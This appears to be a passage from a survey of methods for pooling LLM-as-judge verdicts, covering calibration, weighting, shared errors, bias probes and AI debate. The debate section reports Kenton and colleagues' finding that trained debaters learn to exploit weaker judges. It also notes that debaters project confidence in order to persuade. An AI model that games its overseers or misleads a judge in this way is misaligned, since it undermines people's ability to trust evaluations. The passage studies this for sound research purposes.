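The usual remedy is to recalibrate the pooled probability. An analyst compares it with the outcomes on labelled pairs and fits a curve that converts one into the other. The simplest curve, temperature scaling, multiplies the log-odds of the pooled probability by a constant. This is the same formula that sharpens an average of forecasts, except that an overconfident pool needs a constant below 1. Li preferred beta calibration, which has three constants:

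$$p'=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\left(a\ln p+b\ln(1-p)+c\right)}}.$$

After this correction, the ranking reversed. The full panel had a better log score than the best five judges on all four benchmarks: −0.016 against −0.019 on JudgeBench, −0.006 against −0.007 on RewardBench, −0.006 against −0.013 on RewardBench 2, and −0.012 against −0.014 on LLMBar. Li concludes that analysts should keep weak judges and use their labels for recalibration.

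### Why weak judges could help

Li's reasoning applies even to the judges with accuracies of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6. The two weaker judges never change the verdict, but their votes change how confident the panel should be in it. The verdict is 95% likely to be right if both agree with the first judge, 90% if they split, and 80% if both disagree. Using their votes instead of dropping them slightly improves the expected log score, from −0.325 to −0.311.

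Li proves more generally that adding a judge can never worsen the expected Brier or log score if the analyst knows the true probability that an answer is right for every combination of verdicts. Li states this for independent judges, but the argument also holds for dependent ones. Knowing those probabilities is a demanding assumption. Thirty-eight judges can vote in about 275 billion combinations, so the analyst has to use a simplified model such as the log-odds rule. If that model is imperfect, an extra judge can make the result worse.

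A second theorem, which does need independence, limits how often the weighted vote can be wrong when the two answers are equally likely:

$$\Pr(\text{error})\le\tfrac12\prod_k 2\sqrt{p_k(1-p_k)}.$$

Each judge multiplies the limit by a factor below 1 unless it is right exactly half the time. A judge that is right 30% of the time is as useful as one that is right 70% of the time, because its negative weight reverses its vote. A judge that is right 90% of the time cuts the limit by 40%, but one that is right 60% of the time cuts it by only 2%.

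Li lists several cases where keeping every judge on the panel fails. On LLMBar, one judge gave a readable verdict on only 54% of pairs, two others were right less than half the time, and the best ten judges did very slightly better than the full panel. On RewardBench 2, where the 174 reward models were closely related, adding four more judges with some missing verdicts made the log score slightly worse. Beta calibration also needed at least 30 labelled pairs, and it worked much worse when Li fitted it on easy pairs and applied it to hard ones.

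### Reasons to doubt the reversal

The recalibrated scores are too good to believe. A mean log score of −0.016 means that the panel typically gave the right answer a probability of about 98%. Its accuracy after recalibration was close to 100%, whereas its weighted vote had been right 74% of the time on the same benchmark. Adjusting a single pooled number adds no information about which answer is better, so it should not be able to raise accuracy this much.

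The most likely explanation is that the correct answer had the same label in nearly every pair. A flexible curve could then learn to output that label regardless of the judges' answers and almost always be right. This would also explain why a plain majority vote reached 100% after the same recalibration, and why more flexible curves reached the best score possible under Li's limits on extreme probabilities. If so, the small differences between the full panel and the best five judges mostly reflect how easily the curve could learn the label, and are not evidence of whether weak judges are useful.

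Temperature scaling, which fits a single constant, gives a fairer test because it treats both answers alike and never changes the verdict. It improved the full panel's log score from −1.22 to −0.545 on JudgeBench and from −0.41 to −0.229 on RewardBench. But the best three judges had scored −0.501 and −0.200 without recalibration. On these two benchmarks, the evidence favours recalibrating the pooled probability but does not support keeping every judge.

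### Judges that are too sure and too agreeable

Labels can also correct the faults of individual judges, the most common of which is overconfidence. Tian, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, asked 14 models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, to judge the JudgeBench pairs and state their confidence. The average gap between confidence and accuracy ranged from 12 percentage points for the best two models to 74 for Mistral-Nemo. GPT-4o was right on half the pairs, no better than chance, and its gap was 39 points.

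Weighting votes by confidence did not fix this. A majority vote and a confidence-weighted vote were both right on 80.0% of pairs. Models that nearly always report about 90% confidence get nearly equal weights. Tian and colleagues also gave one model all the judges' verdicts and reasons and had it decide. Accuracy rose to 86.3% with Qwen3-235B in that role but fell to 49.7% with GPT-4o. The method needs no labels, but an analyst would need some to choose the deciding model.

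AI judges can also be reluctant to reject bad work. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 models write feedback on 366 faulty programs by school students and then judge whether each piece of feedback was valid. People spent about 200 hours checking the feedback from five of the models, and labels already existed for a sixth. Most of the judges accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Models that wrote good feedback were not always good judges. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which wrote excellent feedback, rejected 53.5% of the invalid feedback, the highest share of any judge, but it also rejected 16% of the valid feedback.

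Overall accuracy hides this fault because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid. A judge that accepted everything would be right 92.5% of the time and earn a high log-odds weight. The remedy is to give each judge separate weights for acceptances and rejections. If a judge accepts 96% of valid items and rejects 25% of invalid ones, its acceptance is 0.96/0.75 = 1.28 times as likely for a valid item as for an invalid one, which gives a weight of ln(1.28) ≈ 0.25. Its rejection is 0.25/0.04 = 6.25 times as likely for an invalid item as for a valid one, which gives a weight of ln(6.25) ≈ 1.83, so one rejection should outweigh seven acceptances.

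If 14 such judges were independent, three rejections would be enough to make an item more likely invalid than valid, even though most items are valid. Jain and colleagues tried different thresholds on their labelled data and found that a similar rule worked best, which was to discard an item if at least four of the 14 judges rejected it. This rule caught 31% of the invalid feedback, compared with 19% for a majority vote, and accepted 95.5% of the valid feedback. More than a quarter of the invalid items were accepted by all 14 judges, so no way of weighting their votes could have caught those.

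An analyst who only wants to know how often a model is right can correct the total without identifying the individual mistakes. Suppose a share $g$ of the model's outputs are valid, and a judge accepts a share $v^+$ of valid items and rejects a share $v^-$ of invalid ones. The judge will accept a share

$$P=g\,v^++(1-g)(1-v^-)$$

of everything it sees. If the judge above accepts 94% of a model's outputs, solving for $g$ gives about 90%. The correction is fragile with a single judge, since an error of one point in $P$ changes the answer by nearly five. Jain and colleagues therefore fitted the equation to all 14 judges at once, using the human labels to fix the judges' acceptance and rejection rates.

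They tested the method by estimating the share of valid feedback for models whose labels they had held back. With labels for five models, the largest error on the sixth averaged 1.2 percentage points, compared with 2.8 for the four-vote rule and 17.6 for the worst single judge. With no labels, the method's error was 15.8 points. The correction assumes that judges are equally lenient towards every model, which may not hold for a new model that makes subtler mistakes.

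### Weights that change with each question

In *Who Judges the Judge?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025; a different Li) let the weights change from item to item. For each of ten judges, they trained a separate program on human-scored examples to predict whether the judge's score would be close to the human one. Each program used text features such as length, complexity and topic. For each new item, their Jury-on-Demand system selects the judges with the highest predictions and weights their scores by those predictions.

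They measured agreement with human scores by Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings match exactly and 0 if they are unrelated. When judges rated whether an answer stuck to its source documents, Jury-on-Demand scored 0.68. Fixed weights from a regression scored 0.65, the best single judge 0.63 and a plain average 0.58. Part of the advantage came from detecting when a judge was likely to be unreliable. Gemini 2.0 Flash did about as well as the other judges on short answers but overrated long ones, and the system seldom selected it for those.

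Fixed weights sometimes made the results worse. When judges rated whether an answer was complete, the researchers tested three sets of data separately:

| Method | ALCE | ASQA | QASPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average of ten judges | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| Average of the best judges | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Fixed weights from past agreement | 0.23 | 0.34 | 0.24 |
| Fixed weights from a regression | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
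| Jury-on-Demand | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.44 |

Neither fixed weights nor selecting the judges with the best overall records beat the plain average on any of the three sources. The analysts had set the weights using all three sources combined, so a judge could get a high weight from one kind of material and then make the panel less accurate on another. Zheng and Zhang's artificial specialists created the same problem in reverse. Jury-on-Demand avoids this problem by learning from the features of each item, but it requires a large set of human scores, and only some of what the programs learned carried over to new subjects.

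### Ranges stated by language models

All these experiments used votes, scores or probabilities. The classical model usually uses ranges, which language models are bad at stating. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models 400 questions about statistics such as smoking rates, salaries and the share of Germans who are extremely conscientious. The models gave a best estimate and a 95% interval for each. The intervals contained the true value between 9% and 44% of the time, depending on the model and how long it reasoned. Larger models did better: the rate was 43% for Claude Opus 4.5 and under 10% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Longer reasoning made no consistent difference.

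Cooke's test would reject all of these models at a cut-off of 0.05. Even a model at 44% that answered 20 seeds would have a statistical accuracy of about $2\times10^{-10}$ on a version of the test that counts only hits and misses. Without a cut-off, nearly all the weight would go to the least overconfident model.

The errors were regular enough for Hobor and colleagues to correct the intervals with a method called conformal prediction. They used 30% of the answers to measure how large each model's errors were relative to the width of its stated interval, then widened the remaining intervals to match. Suppose a model estimates 40 and gives a range of 35 to 45, which is 10 units wide. If 95% of its errors on the labelled questions were less than three times the stated width, the corrected range is 10 to 70. The correction brought most of the models close to 95% coverage.

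Once the correction makes every model's intervals contain the truth about 95% of the time, statistical accuracy no longer separates the models, and the better ones are those with narrower corrected intervals. A knowledgeable but overconfident model can then receive a large share of the weight.

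## Estimating reliability without answers, and the problem of shared errors

The weights in the last section all came from questions with known answers. Without known answers, an analyst can still estimate the judges' reliability from how often they agree. Two good judges agree often, whereas a good judge and one who guesses agree only by chance.

Suppose three judges each choose between two answers and err independently, and judge $i$ is right with probability $p_i$. Two judges agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate $a_{ij}$ satisfies

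$$2a_{ij}-1=(2p_i-1)(2p_j-1).$$

If judges 1 and 2 agree on 74% of questions, 1 and 3 on 58%, and 2 and 3 on 56%, the left-hand sides are 0.48, 0.16 and 0.12. Then $(2p_1-1)^2=0.48\times0.16/0.12=0.64$, so judge 1 is right 90% of the time. The same steps give 80% for judge 2 and 60% for judge 3. Accuracies of 10%, 20% and 40% would fit equally well, because judges who are nearly always wrong also agree with each other, so the analyst has to assume that the judges are mostly better than chance.

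### The Dawid-Skene model

The statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a general version of this idea in 1979. In their model, each judge has an error table, which records how often the judge gives each verdict for each true answer. A lenient judge, for example, has a low error rate on good answers and a high one on bad answers.

Filling in the tables requires the true answers, which must themselves be estimated from the tables, so the method alternates between the two. It starts with the majority vote as a provisional answer key and uses it to fill in every judge's table. It then applies Bayes' rule to the tables and the votes to get a new probability for each answer, and these probabilities become the next key. The two steps repeat until the estimates stop changing.

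Scored against the majority vote, the three judges above look 88%, 86% and 70% accurate. The weakest judge's score is much too high because its own votes count toward the majority. The next answer key gives those votes less weight, and after many rounds the estimates settle at 90%, 80% and 60%.

### Newer versions for AI judges

Error tables need a lot of data. On a five-point scale each judge's table has 25 cells, and a few hundred items leave most of them nearly empty. Ahn (2026), in *AGORA*, replaces the table with five numbers per judge. Each item $i$ has a hidden quality $\theta_i$, and judge $j$ gives it a score of at least $k$ with probability

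$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\alpha_j\theta_i-\beta_{jk})}}.$$

The thresholds $\beta_{jk}$ describe how strict the judge is, and $\alpha_j$ describes how sharply its scores respond to quality. A judge with $\alpha_j$ near zero has almost no influence.

Other models use comparisons between pairs. The standard one, Bradley-Terry, gives every item a strength $s$, and the probability that $i$ beats $j$ depends on $s_i-s_j$. BT-sigma, introduced in *Who can we trust?* (Qian, Sun and colleagues, 2026), divides this difference by a number $\sigma_k$ for each judge, which is large if the judge's preferences are noisy. Both papers tested their methods on SummEval, a set of 1,600 news summaries with human ratings, and measured how well the panel's ranking correlated with the human one. They calculated the correlations differently, so only numbers in the same column are comparable.

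| | AGORA, five judges | BT-sigma, eight judges |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.521 | 0.452 |
| New model, all judges equally reliable | 0.533 | 0.494 |
| New model, estimated reliability | 0.556 | 0.505 |
| Best single judge on the panel | 0.531 | 0.504 |

In AGORA, most of the gain came from the reliability weights. In BT-sigma, about four fifths of the gain came from fitting a single consistent ranking, and the whole panel did no better than Gemma-2-9B alone with the same ranking model. Choosing the judges well also matters. Gemma-4-31B, which Ahn left out of the five-judge panel, scored 0.566 alone.

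AGORA helps most when there is little data or the panel contains bad judges. With only 50 summaries, it scored 0.550, while Dawid-Skene fell from 0.555 to 0.529, barely above the plain average. When Ahn added up to eight judges that gave random scores, the plain average dropped from 0.536 to 0.436, but AGORA never fell below 0.543. With all 14 of Ahn's candidate judges, which were more evenly matched, AGORA beat the plain average by only 0.577 to 0.572. A much simpler rule, which weights each judge by its average correlation with the others, scored 0.550 on the original panel, against AGORA's 0.556.

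*A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same formula as BT-sigma, but ranks language models instead of individual answers and adds confidence intervals. Ten AI judges compared 20 chatbots from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between pairs of answers. The resulting ranking had a correlation with the ranking from human votes of 0.970 when all the judges counted equally and 0.996 when they were weighted by estimated reliability. Swapping three pairs of neighbours in a list of 20 would also give a correlation of 0.996. In another test, weighting also improved the results of a panel of six weak judges and two strong ones, but the researchers scored the panel against the ranking their own method produced from the full data, which favours that method.

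### When agreement is misleading

All of these models assume that the judges err independently once the quality of the item is taken into account. Suppose five judges are each right 70% of the time and always give the same verdict. A model that treats their votes as independent multiplies the odds by 0.7/0.3 for each vote, which raises them to 69 to 1, a confidence of 98.6%. The verdict is still right only 70% of the time, because the other four votes add no information to the first.

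Shared errors also distort the estimates of reliability. Suppose four judges always agree and are right 70% of the time, while two other judges make independent errors and are each right 80% of the time. The Dawid-Skene model fits these votes best by treating the four judges' shared verdict as the truth. It will estimate that the four are almost perfect and that the two better judges are only 62% accurate, which is how often each agrees with the four.

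Seed questions would correct these accuracies, but the log-odds weights would still give the four judges too much influence. Each of the four would get a weight of 0.85 and each of the other two 1.39, so the four would always outvote the other two, by 3.39 to 2.77, and the panel would be right 70% of the time. If the analyst counted the four as one judge, the two better judges would win whenever they agreed, and the panel would be right 86.4% of the time. The seed record shows that the four judges never differ on a seed, but an analyst who computes each judge's weight separately doesn't use that information.

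### How often models make the same mistakes

Real judges fall somewhere between independence and perfect agreement. If the errors of $n$ equally good judges have an average correlation of $\rho$, a common measure of how many independent judges they are worth is

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}.$$

As $n$ grows, this approaches $1/\rho$. With a correlation of 0.4, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only 2.5 independent judges.

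Kohli found an average correlation of 0.39 among nine judges. On 1,000 items, all nine were right 290 times and all nine were wrong 51 times. Independent judges of the same accuracy would all have been wrong on fewer than one item, on average. If the nine judges gave the same wrong label on each of those 51 items, the panel's unanimous verdicts were wrong about 15% of the time.

Other measurements from 2026 are similar. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labelling, estimated that 21 combinations of model and prompt were worth about 2.6 independent votes. The ten open-weight judges in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) were worth 3.5. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked models for rough estimates of quantities and found a correlation of 0.59 between different models' errors. At that correlation, 30 models are worth 1.65 independent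 models. Removing the 5.5% of items with suspect answers in the key, which could also produce shared errors, changed the shared error by only about 5%.

Mixing models from different developers may not help much. In *SynthAVE*, errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, so a panel with one judge from each family would still be worth at most three independent judges. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* found no clear difference between same-family models and others in how much error they shared. According to *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, neither model family, prompt style nor training seed simply explains the shared errors.

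*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) gives a more direct figure. When models got a multiple-choice question wrong, 87% of them on average picked the same wrong option. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. The paper concludes that the models collectively knew the answers because at least one was right on 98.4% of the questions. But 15 models guessing at random between four options would include at least one right answer 98.7% of the time, so this figure is weak evidence of what they knew.

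### Modelling the dependence

Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, add a term for every pair of judges. An Ising model, which physicists devised to describe magnets, represents many two-way choices that influence one another. If $J_j$ is 1 when judge $j$ accepts an item and 0 when it rejects it, the log-odds that the item is good are

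$$b_0+\sum_j a_jJ_j+\sum_{j<k}b_{jk}J_jJ_k.$$

A negative $b_{jk}$ reduces the credit an item gets when two judges who tend to accept the same bad items both accept it. A simpler version assumes that the judges influence one another in the same way on good and bad items. The pair terms then cancel, leaving a weighted vote whose weights already account for the dependence.

The full version can also use the amount of agreement as evidence. For example, judges might each accept half of the good items and half of the bad ones, but unanimously accept or unanimously reject each good item and split on each bad one. No single judge's verdict would be informative, and the votes would be useless to any method that assumes independence, but whether a large panel was unanimous would show almost perfectly which items are good.

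The researchers tested ten judges, including three Claude models, on whether a passage answers a question, whether a comment is toxic and whether a summary is correct. They fitted their statistical models without labels, using an alternating procedure like Dawid and Skene's.

| Accuracy | Relevance | Toxicity | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 80.4% | 69.5% | 56.1% |
| Weighted vote, assuming independence | 82.0% | 69.4% | 73.7% |
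| Ising model, simpler version | 89.9% | 78.0% | 80.6% |
| Ising model, full version | 91.2% | 79.2% | 80.1% |

The gains of 7 to 10 points over the independent weighted vote are large, and they came from the same votes. However, the model has many more numbers to estimate, since ten judges form 45 pairs. The experiments used between 1,000 and 3,000 unlabelled items.

Pair terms describe which judges err together but not why. *CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) instead looks for causes that affect many judges at once, such as a preference for long answers. It attributes the correlations between judges' scores partly to direct links between a few judges and partly to a small number of hidden factors that influence most of the panel. It assumes the strongest factor is quality, treats the others as biases, and weights the judges by how closely their scores follow the quality factor. On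 a set of peer reviews, one of the supposed biases had a correlation of 0.49 with review length.

The researchers tested CARE with 11 to 20 small judges on 12 datasets. On the six that used numerical scores, its error was always the lowest. The largest improvement they report, 26.8%, is a comparison with majority voting on a dataset called UltraFeedback, where a plain average was already much better than a majority vote. Compared with the average, CARE reduced the error by 9%. (An earlier account of the method, *From Many Voices to One*, reported reductions of up to 25%.)

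On pairwise preferences, one version of CARE was less accurate than plain averaging on three of the datasets, scoring 54% against 63% on one of them. Another version, which uses the scores of three groups of judges at a time, beat plain averaging on the same three. In Ahn's separate test on SummEval, CARE scored 0.544, which was better than plain averaging but slightly below Dawid-Skene, a method that doesn't account for shared biases.

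### Changing the answers to expose a bias

The assumption that the strongest shared factor is quality fails if length influences the judges' scores more than quality does. *VoirDire* (Shin and Sala, 2026) proves that agreement between judges alone cannot identify which factor is quality. In the paper's simplest case, two unrelated factors influence the scores equally strongly. Swapping the labels "quality" and "length" leaves the pattern of scores the same, so the analyst could not determine which factor to keep, however many scores they collected.

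Their solution, which they name after the questioning of jurors before a trial, is to run an experiment on the judges. VoirDire changes a superficial feature of an answer, for example by adding formatting, removing repetition or swapping the order of two candidates, and has the same judges score it again. If the change left the quality alone, any movement in the scores is bias or noise. The method collects these movements in a matrix $G$, uses it to shrink the affected part of the scores, and then chooses the weights $w$ that maximise

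$$\frac{\text{variance of the panel's score across items}}{w^{\top}Gw+\rho\lVert w\rVert^2}.$$

The numerator favours weights that distinguish between items. The first term in the denominator penalises weights that make the panel react to superficial changes. The second term discourages extreme weights, and the analyst sets its size, $\rho$.

With 32 altered answers for each kind of change, VoirDire had the lowest error on all six datasets with numerical scores and the highest accuracy on five of the six other datasets. Compared with the best alternative on each dataset, it reduced error by an average of 7.4% and raised accuracy by an average of 2.2 points. On Chatbot Arena it was right on 64.6% of the pairs, compared with 59.6% for CARE and 55.1% for a plain average. CARE did better on a dataset of toxic comments, where its accuracy was 74.7% and VoirDire's was 73.9%.

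Shin and Sala also measured the bias directly. When another model rewrote answers with emojis and richer formatting, the plain average of the judges' scores moved by 0.51 on a ten-point scale, CARE's score by 0.42 and VoirDire's by 0.30. Adding references moved them by 0.33, 0.29 and 0.23 respectively. VoirDire's score therefore still moved more than half as much as the plain average in both tests.

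The method still uses some labels, because the researchers chose the kinds of change and the settings with a labelled validation set. It also depends on someone suspecting the bias, although adjusting for related changes helped too. For example, adjusting for numbered lists provided 77% of the benefit of adjusting for the formatting changes themselves. The method probably couldn't expose a false belief that all the judges hold, since rewording a wrong answer doesn't make them less convinced by it.

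### Dependence and proxy weights in human panels

Human experts also share mistakes, as the polar ice-sheet panel showed. Kevin Wilson (2017), in *An investigation of dependence in expert judgement studies with multiple experts*, points out that most rules for combining experts' judgements assume the experts are independent, even though people in the same field often have similar training and sources.

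AI forecasters' errors may be more correlated than people's. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o with a Claude and a Gemini model on 568 forecasting questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77. The typical range for human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3. At a correlation of 0.77, even a large number of models would be equivalent to at most 1.3 independent ones, while a large crowd of people with a correlation of 0.2 would be equivalent to five.

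Part of that gap may come from the questions. If two forecasters both give a fair coin a probability close to 50%, both will be off by about 0.5 in the same direction on every toss, and their errors will have a correlation close to 1 even though neither has made a mistake. Forecasters who have all read the evidence well will look dependent for the same reason. A fair comparison would test people and models on the same questions, but the human range comes from earlier research.

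When human experts have no seed record, analysts can weight them by their behaviour. In *Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures*, Hanea, Wilkinson and colleagues (2021) tried weights based on factors such as people's reasoning, engagement, prior knowledge and willingness to change their minds. On three datasets, most of these methods did better than a plain average or median, but most performed similarly to each other. Such proxies seem less promising for AI judges. A person who gives several reasons has probably thought about the question, but a language model will give as many as the prompt requests.

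### What seed questions add

If every judge on a panel always chooses the longer of two answers, the judges will agree perfectly and never contradict themselves, so any method based on agreement will rate them highly. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that without the true answers, nobody can tell a consistent, biased majority from a correct minority. But on seed questions where the longer answer is right half the time, every judge would score 50% and get a log-odds weight of zero.

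Seeds where the longer answer is usually right would hide the same bias. If the longer answer is right on 80% of the seeds, judges who always pick it will score 80% without assessing what either answer says. An analyst who suspects a particular bias can therefore choose seeds where the biased choice is wrong, such as ones where the shorter answer is right.

The analyst can also use a few hundred seeds to estimate how much the judges' errors overlap. Two judges who are each right 90% of the time will each make about 20 mistakes on 200 seeds. If they err independently, they should both be wrong on about two of these questions, but with a correlation of 0.4 they would both be wrong on about nine. The analyst can then discount their agreement on the target questions, assuming their errors overlap about as much there.

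Even a small set of seeds can help the methods that otherwise rely on agreement. The strongest of CARE's hidden factors may not be quality, so Zhao and colleagues suggest using a few human ratings to identify which one is. But seeds can only expose errors that judges make on them. If every judge has learned the same outdated fact about a drug, testing them on arithmetic questions won't reveal it.

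## Experiments on debate: weighting debaters and debate verdicts

The quality of a debate verdict depends on the arguments as well as the judge. The same judge may do well when a critic finds the flaw in an answer and badly when the critic misses it. An analyst who wants to weight debate verdicts by past performance therefore has to decide whether to measure the performance of the judge, a debater, or the whole procedure.

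### What could carry a weight

One experiment can supply all three records. The analyst runs debates on seed questions, asks the judge after each debate for the probability that answer A is correct, and scores that probability against the truth.

To weight judges, the analyst shows them the same transcripts and compares their Brier or log scores. These weights are useful when several judges rule on one debate.

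Debaters are harder to score, because a debater who wins often may simply be persuasive. Suppose debater X wins 90% of its debates when it argues for the correct answer and 80% when it argues for the wrong one, while debater Y wins 70% and 30%. If each is equally likely to get either side, an answer that X defends successfully is right 53% of the time, and one that Y defends successfully is right 70% of the time. Y's wins are therefore better evidence, even though Y wins less often. The analyst can also compare the judge's scores with and without a given debater, much as Budescu and Chen measured what each forecaster added to a crowd.

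The analyst can instead treat the debaters, the judge, the prompts and the number of rounds as a single forecaster with a single record. This is the safest choice because it tests the exact setup that will answer the target questions, but the number of possible setups grows quickly. Five models can form 30 teams of two debaters and a separate judge, so testing each team on 200 seeds takes 6,000 debates.

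### Records that depend on the pairing

Testing every team would be unnecessary if a good judge or debater were equally good in any company. The experiments suggest otherwise. Carro and colleagues had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate 100 questions, each in two orders, and showed the debates to a range of AI judges. These are the results for judges with no implanted beliefs:

| Judge | Accuracy before the debate | Accuracy after |
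|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the changes for GPT-5.2 and Gemma were statistically significant. Still, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 were half a point apart in accuracy before the debates and more than 11 points apart afterward. An analyst who tested them without debates would give them nearly equal log-odds weights, 1.72 and 1.76. Weights based on their accuracy after the debates would be 2.24 and 1.32.

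The debaters matter as much as the judge. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), the debaters could read a science-fiction story that the judges could not, so the debate gave the judges information they lacked. The same year, Kenton et al. tested weak AI judges on problems the judges could read in full and found smaller gains over consultancy. The comparison with consultancy can also make debate look better than it is. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that these experiments assigned the consultant the wrong answer half the time, whereas a consultant free to choose would presumably defend it less often.

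Elasky and colleagues removed that handicap. In their experiments, one model proposed its own answer to a programming problem or a logic puzzle, and a critic could agree or disagree. They scored the judge's verdicts by macro-F1, which gives equal importance to recognising correct and wrong answers, however rare either kind is.

| Debaters | Judge | Task | Gain over consultancy, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
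| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 |

Qwen3.5-35B benefited a great deal from a larger critic when it was the judge, but it didn't help Qwen3-4B when it was the critic. In the three pairings where the critic helped, the judges accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected correct ones about as often as before. In the other two, the judges checked the answers much less after a critic's statement and treated the critic's disagreement as evidence in itself. A simpler prompt cut the gain for the larger Qwen pair from 14.0 points to 7.3. Almost all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, so an analyst could probably leave out the rebuttals and spend the money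 on more seeds.

A record can also become outdated when the debaters are trained further. Kenton and colleagues found that a model learned to exploit a weaker judge sooner, although an extra round of debate could offset this. They also warn that a critic may learn to exploit the judge unless the training limits what the players can do. A procedure that scored well on seeds at the start of training would need retesting later.

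### Calibration after a debate

Most debate experiments report only accuracy, but *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) also measured people's Brier scores before and after they took part. The average improved from 0.272 to 0.231 with debate and worsened from 0.266 to 0.335 with consultancy, which left people badly overconfident. Both groups started slightly worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by always answering 50%, and only the debate group ended up better. The advantage of debate over consultancy was more than three times as large for people with mainstream beliefs as for sceptics, so one weight per judge may hide large differences between topics.

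The human judges in the experiments by Carro and colleagues were also overconfident, though the more confident ones were right more often. After reading a debate, judges were right 61.3% of the time overall. Those who reported at least 75% confidence were right 74% of the time, and those who reported at least 85% were right 75% of the time. Those who reported less than 85% were right about 56% of the time. An analyst with these figures could reasonably give confident judges more weight, but should treat a stated 90% as roughly 75%.

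### Why a debater's confidence is a poor guide

When the organiser assigns the sides, it can be a mistake to give more weight to the debater that says it is more confident. Each debater's job is to persuade the judge, and sounding certain may help, so the confidence it expresses is part of its case.

Debaters' private estimates are not much better. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) ran 60 policy debates between ten models, which privately estimated their chances of winning as each debate went on. Only one side could win, so the two sides' estimates should have added up to 100%, but the average estimate for each debater was 72.9% at the start and 83% by the end. In 37 of the debates, both sides put their chances at 75% or more. A debater who always says 83% and wins half the time has a Brier score of 0.36, worse than the 0.25 it would get by always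 saying 50%. Bluffing is an unlikely explanation for the overconfidence because the estimates were private.

The analyst should also ask for the debater's probability that the claim is true, rather than its chance of winning, because a debater facing a weak judge could correctly expect to win with a false claim. The analyst should ask in a separate conversation before assigning the debater a side. Elasky and colleagues did something similar by recording whether the critic agreed with the answer before anyone made a speech, so they could score the critic's judgement separately from its skill at arguing.

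Assigning sides can make debaters' answers less accurate. Lin and Hooi (2025), in *Enhancing Multi-Agent Debate System Performance via Confidence Expression*, tested GPT-4o-mini and Phi-4 on a set of hard calculations. The pair got 69.3% right when they discussed the problems freely, but 59.0% under a method that required Phi-4 to oppose GPT-4o-mini and left the decision to a moderator. Phi-4 alone got 76.0%. Lin and Hooi observed that the model in the opposing role gave wrong answers even to questions it could answer correctly.

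### How models react to contradiction

Confidence also changes during a debate for reasons that have little to do with the evidence. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked models which of two latitudes was correct for a given city. They then gave each model the answer and stated accuracy of a fictional adviser, described as another model, and asked for a final choice. The researchers varied the adviser's answer and accuracy, and whether the model could see its own first answer. They calibrated the probabilities the model gave to each option and used them to measure its confidence.

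Most of the analysis concerns Gemma 3 12B, which changed its answer 13.1% of the time when it could see its first answer and 32.5% when it couldn't. Without any advice, seeing its first answer left the model 21 percentage points too confident. When that answer was hidden, opposing advice lowered the model's confidence about 2.6 times as much as Bayes' rule would, while advice that agreed raised it about 1.1 times as much.

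Under Bayes' rule, a model should switch only if the adviser is more likely to be right than the model is. If the adviser is right 50%, 60% or 70% of the time, the model should keep any answer in which it has more than 50%, 60% or 70% confidence, respectively. With its first answer hidden, Gemma usually switched unless its confidence exceeded 77%, 92% or 96%, so even an adviser no better than a coin toss could change its answer.

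A debater can normally see its own earlier statements while an opponent contradicts them. In the experimental condition closest to this, the two errors largely cancelled and left Gemma about 9 points overconfident. There is no reason to expect them to cancel as closely elsewhere, and the advice contained no arguments, so the size of the effect in a real debate is uncertain. In the version published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026, Kumaran and colleagues report the same two biases in several models and in both reasoning and factual tasks.

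### Discussion or just voting?

In the other kind of debate, several models discuss a question and then vote, without a separate judge. Any improvement could come from the discussion or from having several votes. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) separated these effects by comparing discussion among five copies of a model with a majority vote on their first answers. It tested three ways of organising the discussion, each with two, three or five rounds. The table shows average accuracy on seven benchmarks.

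| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One copy alone | 72.0% | 62.0% |
| Best form of discussion | 73.8% | 69.9% |
| Majority vote without discussion | 76.9% | 72.4% |

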